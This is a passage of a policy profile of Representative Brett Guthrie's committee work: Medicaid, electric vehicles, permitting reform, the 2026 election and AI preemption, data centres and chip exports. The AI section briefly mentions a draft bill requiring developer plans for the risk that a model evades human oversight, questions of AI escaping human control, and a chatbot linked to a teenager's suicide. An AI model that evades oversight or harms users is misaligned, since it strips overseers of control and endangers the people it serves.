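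Ranking member Frank Pallone of New Jersey and other Democrats answered that millions of people would lose their insurance to pay for tax cuts that mostly benefited the rich. They expected many people who had jobs or should have been exempt to lose coverage because of paperwork. Hospitals would then have to treat more patients who couldn't pay, a particular problem in rural areas.

The evidence on work requirements mostly supports the Democrats. Arkansas introduced one in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a judge stopped it the following year. Harvard researchers surveyed low-income adults there and found no increase in employment. More than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt, but many had not heard of it or didn't know how to report their hours.

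Guthrie's argument also has a problem that doesn't depend on Arkansas. The work requirement saves money mainly because fewer people will be on Medicaid. If nearly everyone complied and stayed enrolled, most of the $326 billion in savings would disappear. Guthrie could still defend the rule by arguing that people who refuse to work shouldn't get free coverage, but he can't count on both the full savings and high compliance.

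His argument was better supported for some of the checks. The law requires states to look for people enrolled in more than one state at once, which shouldn't take coverage away from anyone entitled to it. But this accounts for only a small part of the savings.

The CBO's numbers are forecasts, and the actual results will depend largely on how states run the new system. A state that can confirm work from payroll data will probably remove fewer people by mistake than one that makes everybody file reports. The national deadline for the work requirement is January 2027, so its full effects will appear only after Guthrie is no longer chair.

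### Electric cars and the battery plants at home

When Guthrie won the chairmanship, Axios reported that he wanted to use it to end "EV mandates" and scale back the Inflation Reduction Act. He has called climate change "a real and serious threat" on his website. Axios noted that his district had a new $2 billion electric-vehicle battery plant, which he had praised as part of a "battery corridor", and asked whether the plant would affect his view of the act's tax credits.

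It doesn't seem to have changed his votes. Guthrie did not sign an August 2024 letter in which 18 House Republicans, including Buddy Carter, asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal all of the energy credits. He voted for the 2025 budget law, which ended the credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars bought after 30 September 2025. The law kept a credit for companies that make batteries in the United States but added restrictions on those with links to China. The Ways and Means Committee writes tax law, so Energy and Commerce's records can't show whether Guthrie argued privately for the manufacturing credit.

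His committee had more say over vehicle rules. Its part of the budget bill would have repealed federal limits on car emissions that encouraged manufacturers to sell more electric models. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that a similar repeal in the Senate bill broke the reconciliation rules, and the repeal did not become law.

Congress had more success against California, which had federal permission to require all new cars sold there to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. About a dozen other states had adopted some or all of its rules. Guthrie and other Republicans argued that this amounted to a national mandate, because carmakers could not ignore so much of the market. Congress revoked the permission in 2025. California sued, and Democrats objected that the parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had concluded that the fast procedure Republicans used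 did not apply.

Guthrie's position is consistent if he thinks companies should be free to build electric cars but governments shouldn't force anyone to sell them. But his district's factories were built for a market that the rules and credits helped create. In December 2025 Ford announced about 1,600 layoffs at its battery plant in Glendale, also in the district, and said it would convert the plant to make batteries for energy storage. Ford cited weak demand and high costs as well as changes in regulation, so the layoffs can't be blamed on Congress alone.

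### Permitting reform

Large energy projects often need approval from several federal agencies. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the agencies must first study how a project would affect the environment, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. Developers of both pipelines and wind farms complain that the process takes years.

In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing on Permitting Reform*, Guthrie said his committee had held 18 hearings on the subject and heard 81 witnesses. He said this work led to the POWER Act, a collection of changes to the Federal Power Act, the Clean Air Act and other laws.

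Congress eventually passed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee wrote it with Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November 2026. The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour, and Trump signed it two days later.

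The law narrows the scope of environmental reviews and sets deadlines for them. Anyone challenging a project in court now has 150 days to sue instead of five years, and must have taken part in the formal public comment process. New data centres also need a plan to pay for the extra power they use.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from Guthrie's committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) lists the committee's "priorities" in the law. Some are subjects the committee handles, including pipelines, hydropower, nuclear licensing and the cleanup of polluted industrial land. But the list also includes NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, which mainly belong to other House committees, and it omits the Clean Air Act, which was central to Guthrie's description of the POWER Act. The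 committee could also have shared a priority with the Senate without writing the provision. Only comparing the wording of the two bills could show what the senators took from the House.

Guthrie supported the law with reservations. He told the Rules Committee that he was worried about "federalizing our grid". In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026), he named three concerns:

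- **Transmission planning:** who decides where new long-distance power lines go.
- **Cost allocation:** how customers in different states share the bill for a line.
- **Eminent domain:** the power to take private land for a project in return for payment.

The law does expand federal authority over interstate transmission, as EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reported, so his worry had a basis. Supporters of a stronger federal role argue that without it, a single state can block a line that would benefit a whole region. Guthrie said he had tried to soften these provisions "to the extent possible", but did not say what he had changed.

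Most House Democrats opposed the law for other reasons. Their leaders said it "eliminates judicial review", which is an exaggeration, since people can still sue within the new limits. Their stronger complaint was that nothing in the law guaranteed that the Trump administration, which has blocked wind projects, would approve more low-carbon power. Other Democrats thought the party should have waited until January, when it would have majorities in both chambers and could negotiate a better deal.

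The administration predicts that the law will bring $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. Jason Grumet, who leads a clean-energy trade group, expects permits for major projects to take two or three years instead of six to eight. Both forecasts come from supporters of the law, which is too new to have produced results.

### The 2026 election

Guthrie won re-election on 3 November 2026 with 62.8% of the vote, down from 73.1% in 2024. Democrat Megan Wingfield, a mechanic, received 35.1%, and an independent received the other 2.1%. Wingfield had spent less than $8,000 by mid-October, while Guthrie's campaign had spent $4.9 million, so her campaign is unlikely to explain much of his decline.

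Republicans did badly almost everywhere that year. James Comer, the Republican in the neighbouring 1st district, lost about seven points compared with 2024, and Guthrie lost about ten. The independent may account for some of the difference, since Guthrie had only one opponent in 2024. Anger over Medicaid could be another reason, but Comer voted for the same budget law, and the returns don't show why people voted the way they did.

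Democrats gained at least 40 House seats and will hold at least 250 of the 435, according to *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. Their majority will give them control of Energy and Commerce in January 2027, and Pallone is the obvious candidate to chair it.

Guthrie will probably become ranking member. Parties make many decisions about committee leaders informally after an election, and K&L Gates expects the formal ones in January, when the new Congress meets. House Republicans limit members to three consecutive terms as chair or ranking member of a committee. Guthrie has served only one, so he can remain the committee's senior Republican if his colleagues want him to.

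## Artificial intelligence: what Guthrie's statements and the committee's bills show

Guthrie had written no major AI legislation before he became chair, but the job gave him a major role in the debate over whether states should be able to regulate AI. Under what is called preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from acting on a subject at all. Companies often ask for preemption because one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. Congress usually writes the national rule at the same time, but the AI moratorium in the 2025 budget bill would have blocked the state laws first and left the national rule for later.

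### The AI moratorium

The committee's AI text, which Guthrie released on 11 May 2025, gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered software whose scores or recommendations influence or replace human decisions, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

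Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), from a group that opposed the measure, reproduces the version the House passed. A state law could escape the ban if it met three conditions:

- Its main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, or to simplify permits and other procedures for it.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or a liability rule, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
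- Any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

States could also enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties. Republicans added this exception shortly before the House vote, when they also reworded the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

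Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, said that states could still use ordinary consumer protection laws against AI companies, provided the laws did not single out AI. The wording made this less certain than he suggested. The three conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all of them, and a general fraud law would have failed the first because its purpose is not to help AI spread. Anyone defending Obernolte's reading would have had to argue that such a law does not "regulate" AI at all.

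The laws at stake included those on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, which half the states had passed, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those with criminal penalties would have survived at least in part, but a law that only let a candidate sue probably would not have. Legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to a count in The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025).

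At the committee's markup, ranking member Frank Pallone proposed removing the moratorium, but the committee rejected the proposal 29 to 24. The House then passed the moratorium as part of the budget bill.

In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas replaced the direct ban with a threat to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted that approach under the budget rules, but several Republicans still objected. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including some on child safety. Their deal collapsed within days, and Blackburn joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill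 in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

### What Guthrie argued, and what others argued

The Markup describes Guthrie as the person who introduced the moratorium. He released the committee's text but did not claim to have devised it. He credited Obernolte and other members of the House AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traced the idea further back, to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer proposed a "learning period" in May 2024, modelled on a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access.

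Guthrie argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and so help China. "We know we have to have a national standard," he said at the markup, but he admitted that Congress had not produced one. In June he told a Media Institute lunch that the US needed brain power, capital, energy and "the right regulatory structure" to beat China, and already had the first two. "It's either going to be us or it's going to be China," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

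Obernolte made arguments absent from Guthrie's reported remarks. He said the moratorium would help small companies more than large ones, and that state legislators resisted national rules because they felt "creative ownership" of their own. The measure also needed a budget justification to survive in the Senate, and he argued that conflicting state laws could interfere with the $500 million modernisation program. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) warned that the parliamentarian might consider any budget effect incidental.

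Politicians from both parties opposed the moratorium, and 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter against it. Most Republican governors also opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Some Democratic state legislators argued that it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. But Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a pause, though he wanted it to last two to four years.

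The objections from safety and consumer groups were more about timing. Brad Carson, who leads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI to social media, where Congress had delayed safeguards for a decade. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute pointed to a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. At a House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a week after the full committee approved the moratorium, Kak said that similar products were multiplying and that rules had to come before the harm.

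Before that hearing, Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for the House Energy and Commerce Hearing* noted that Kentucky had just passed a law, with wide bipartisan support, requiring disclosure when AI is used in public decisions. It is debatable whether the moratorium would have blocked this rule, which Kentucky set mainly for its own agencies.

Guthrie told state critics, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." That may fairly describe his intentions, but the moratorium would have put nothing in place of the state laws it blocked until Congress acted. Its text contained no federal standard and no deadline for Congress to write one. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the committee, argued that a moratorium would make further inaction certain. "Certain" is too strong, but companies that no longer faced state laws would have had much less reason to want a federal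 one.

Guthrie was never firmly committed to the moratorium's ten-year length. Mueller (2025), in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*, reported that on 11 June Guthrie predicted the Senate would shorten it and said he wanted "enough time for us to get a bill", preferably a bipartisan one. He also admitted that "we didn't socialize it" enough among Republicans. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. Two weeks later Guthrie said that its inclusion should not have surprised anyone. He had a point, since the text had been public since May, but his earlier admission better explains what happened in the Senate.

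Guthrie supported the five-year compromise and said he was surprised when the Senate rejected the whole idea, according to Radio Ink's *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection*. He still wanted to freeze state laws, and he thought Congress could then pass a national standard within two years. The original moratorium would have lasted ten years, five times as long as he estimated Congress would need.

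### Later attempts at preemption

House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. StateScoop reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise was promoting the plan. California's attorney general objected in a letter to congressional leaders on 21 November, arguing that state regulation had evidently not driven the industry away, since California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies (California Attorney General, 2025). On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Guthrie's part in this attempt is unclear.

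His next public commitment came on 20 March 2026, when the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation that included preemption of state laws. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Guthrie, Scalise, Speaker Mike Johnson and two other committee chairs promised to work with Democrats on a "national framework". Their statement mentioned children's safety and competition with China but not state laws. Because it was a joint statement by five people, it shows what Guthrie was willing to endorse but not necessarily his own wording.

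When Axios asked about the committee's involvement for *AI+ Government* (2026), the committee's spokesman pointed to Guthrie's essay from earlier that year, *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the White House's plan matched it. Axios expected trouble over preemption and children's online safety. On the latter, Guthrie's committee had approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the Senate would not accept.

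The most detailed proposal came from two committee members. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment before formal introduction. Four other members joined them, but Guthrie did not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its main provisions:

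- **Preemption:** for three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people and companies use them.
- **Safety plans:** developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage.
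- **Internal use:** the plans would have to cover models that developers use inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.
- **Penalties:** violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and, unlike it, put federal duties in place of the state laws it blocked.

| Proposal | Length of preemption | State laws affected | Federal duties for developers |
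|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | Most laws regulating AI | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Five years | Fewer, with exemptions including some child safety laws | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years | Laws on model development | Safety plans and penalties |

Carson nevertheless called preemption a "generational mistake" because the draft would turn existing state protections into a limit that no state could exceed. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the draft the day it appeared (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A blog post by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance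 Framework*, reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

In July, supporters introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan later revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it would not override stronger state laws. It therefore lacks the single national standard Guthrie had asked for.

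Neither proposal has become law. Guthrie's opinion of them is unknown, and it is unclear whether his committee held a hearing or vote on either. Even if it held none, that would be weak evidence of his views, because chairs hold back bills not only when they dislike them but also when the bills lack the votes to pass or party leaders prefer another plan.

### Electricity and the race with China

Guthrie talks about energy more than any other part of AI policy. His first big hearing on AI, in April 2025, was titled "Converting Energy into Intelligence". It came about after he heard Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, present a book on AI that Schmidt had written with Henry Kissinger. Guthrie explained in his *Opening Statement* (2025) that he thought all of Congress should hear the presentation.

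He has repeated the argument since. In Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Guthrie* (2025), he warned that China would overtake the US in nuclear power. Guthrie (2026), in *American AI Dominance Will Require Baseload Power*, argued that the US needs power plants that can run around the clock to lead in AI. That same month he said the US had the talent and money to stay ahead but not the energy or regulation, according to *E&C Chairman Guthrie Warns Without Permitting Reform America Will Lose the AI Race to China* (2026) by the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group.

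This argument has considerable merit, because data centres need enormous amounts of power and China has been building power plants much faster than the US. At the April 2025 hearing, Troy Balderson of Ohio said that data centres in the middle of his state would need 5,000 megawatts by 2030, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. But permits are only part of the problem, since faster permits don't produce more turbines. Schmidt told Balderson's colleague Gabe Evans that new gas plants faced backlogs of years because of high demand, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*. Guthrie's list of what the US needs also leaves out advanced chips, where American export controls have held China back.

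President Trump had persuaded companies to pledge that they would cover their own energy costs, and on 10 June 2026 Guthrie said he wanted to put that pledge "into statute". His committee had held a hearing in April on a draft Ratepayer Protection Act. Quiñones (2026), in *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*, described the draft as requiring large users to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. The new permitting law partly serves the same aim by requiring payment plans from data centres.

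### Data centres at home

By then data centres had become contentious in Guthrie's own district. Breckinridge and Daviess counties passed one-year moratoriums on construction or applications, and Meade County rejected a project after 3,000 people signed a petition. In Hancock County, by contrast, the Bitcoin mining company TeraWulf plans to build a data centre on the site of a former aluminium smelter, with investment that could reach $14 billion. Opponents say more than 600 smelter workers had hoped to get their jobs back.

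In *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026), Guthrie said it was "fair to be concerned", but that refusing all development could shut communities out of a future industry. He also opposed the national moratorium on data centres that Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed.

That same month he asked the White House and the FBI to investigate whether China was behind some of the opposition. He said Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign". This is hard to reconcile with his more sympathetic remarks. Foreign campaigns could exist elsewhere, but the opposition in his district looks local. Maranda McDaniel, who started a petition in Daviess County, had been lobbying county and city officials and had not contacted Guthrie's office.

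He also said that "local values and local stakeholders" should drive AI development, which may seem inconsistent with wanting to freeze state AI laws. The two positions can fit together if he thinks communities should decide what gets built near them and Congress should set rules for products that cross state lines.

### Chip exports and biology

On 18 November 2026 Guthrie wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia and to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on advanced chips, asking both for briefings by 2 December. The letters followed press reports about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* calls the Megaspeed executive an "alleged Chinese intelligence asset".

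Guthrie wrote that the reports raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with export law and its security controls. He did not say that the company had broken the law, and the letters were requests, not subpoenas. The House Foreign Affairs Committee mainly handles export controls, but Guthrie based his request on his own committee's authority over interstate commerce and supply chains. Whether the briefings took place is unknown.

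The committee's oversight subcommittee had examined a different danger in December 2025, at a hearing on AI and biology. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a doctor, chaired the hearing and asked whether existing safeguards were adequate. One witness, Dr. Pannu, told members Congress could require companies that make custom DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) does not mention Guthrie, but it contains only selected exchanges. He may have attended the hearing, since the full committee's chair belongs to every subcommittee.

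### Catastrophic risk and his manufacturing career

No statement by Guthrie has come to light on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. His reported remarks on the moratorium, data centres and chips were mostly about state laws and electricity, so his silence is no evidence that he dismisses the danger. He evidently thinks AI needs some safeguards, since "Safeguards" is one of the three pillars in the title of his 2026 essay, but the word could refer to anything from children's safety to weapons. Schmidt and Kissinger's book discusses human control of AI, but Guthrie's enthusiasm for the presentation doesn't show that he shares their concerns.

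In his reported remarks on AI, Guthrie argues against state-by-state rules by citing competition with China, the need for one national standard and Congress's power over interstate commerce. He does not mention the Trace Die Cast factory in those remarks, though his campaign biography draws lessons about government from his years there.
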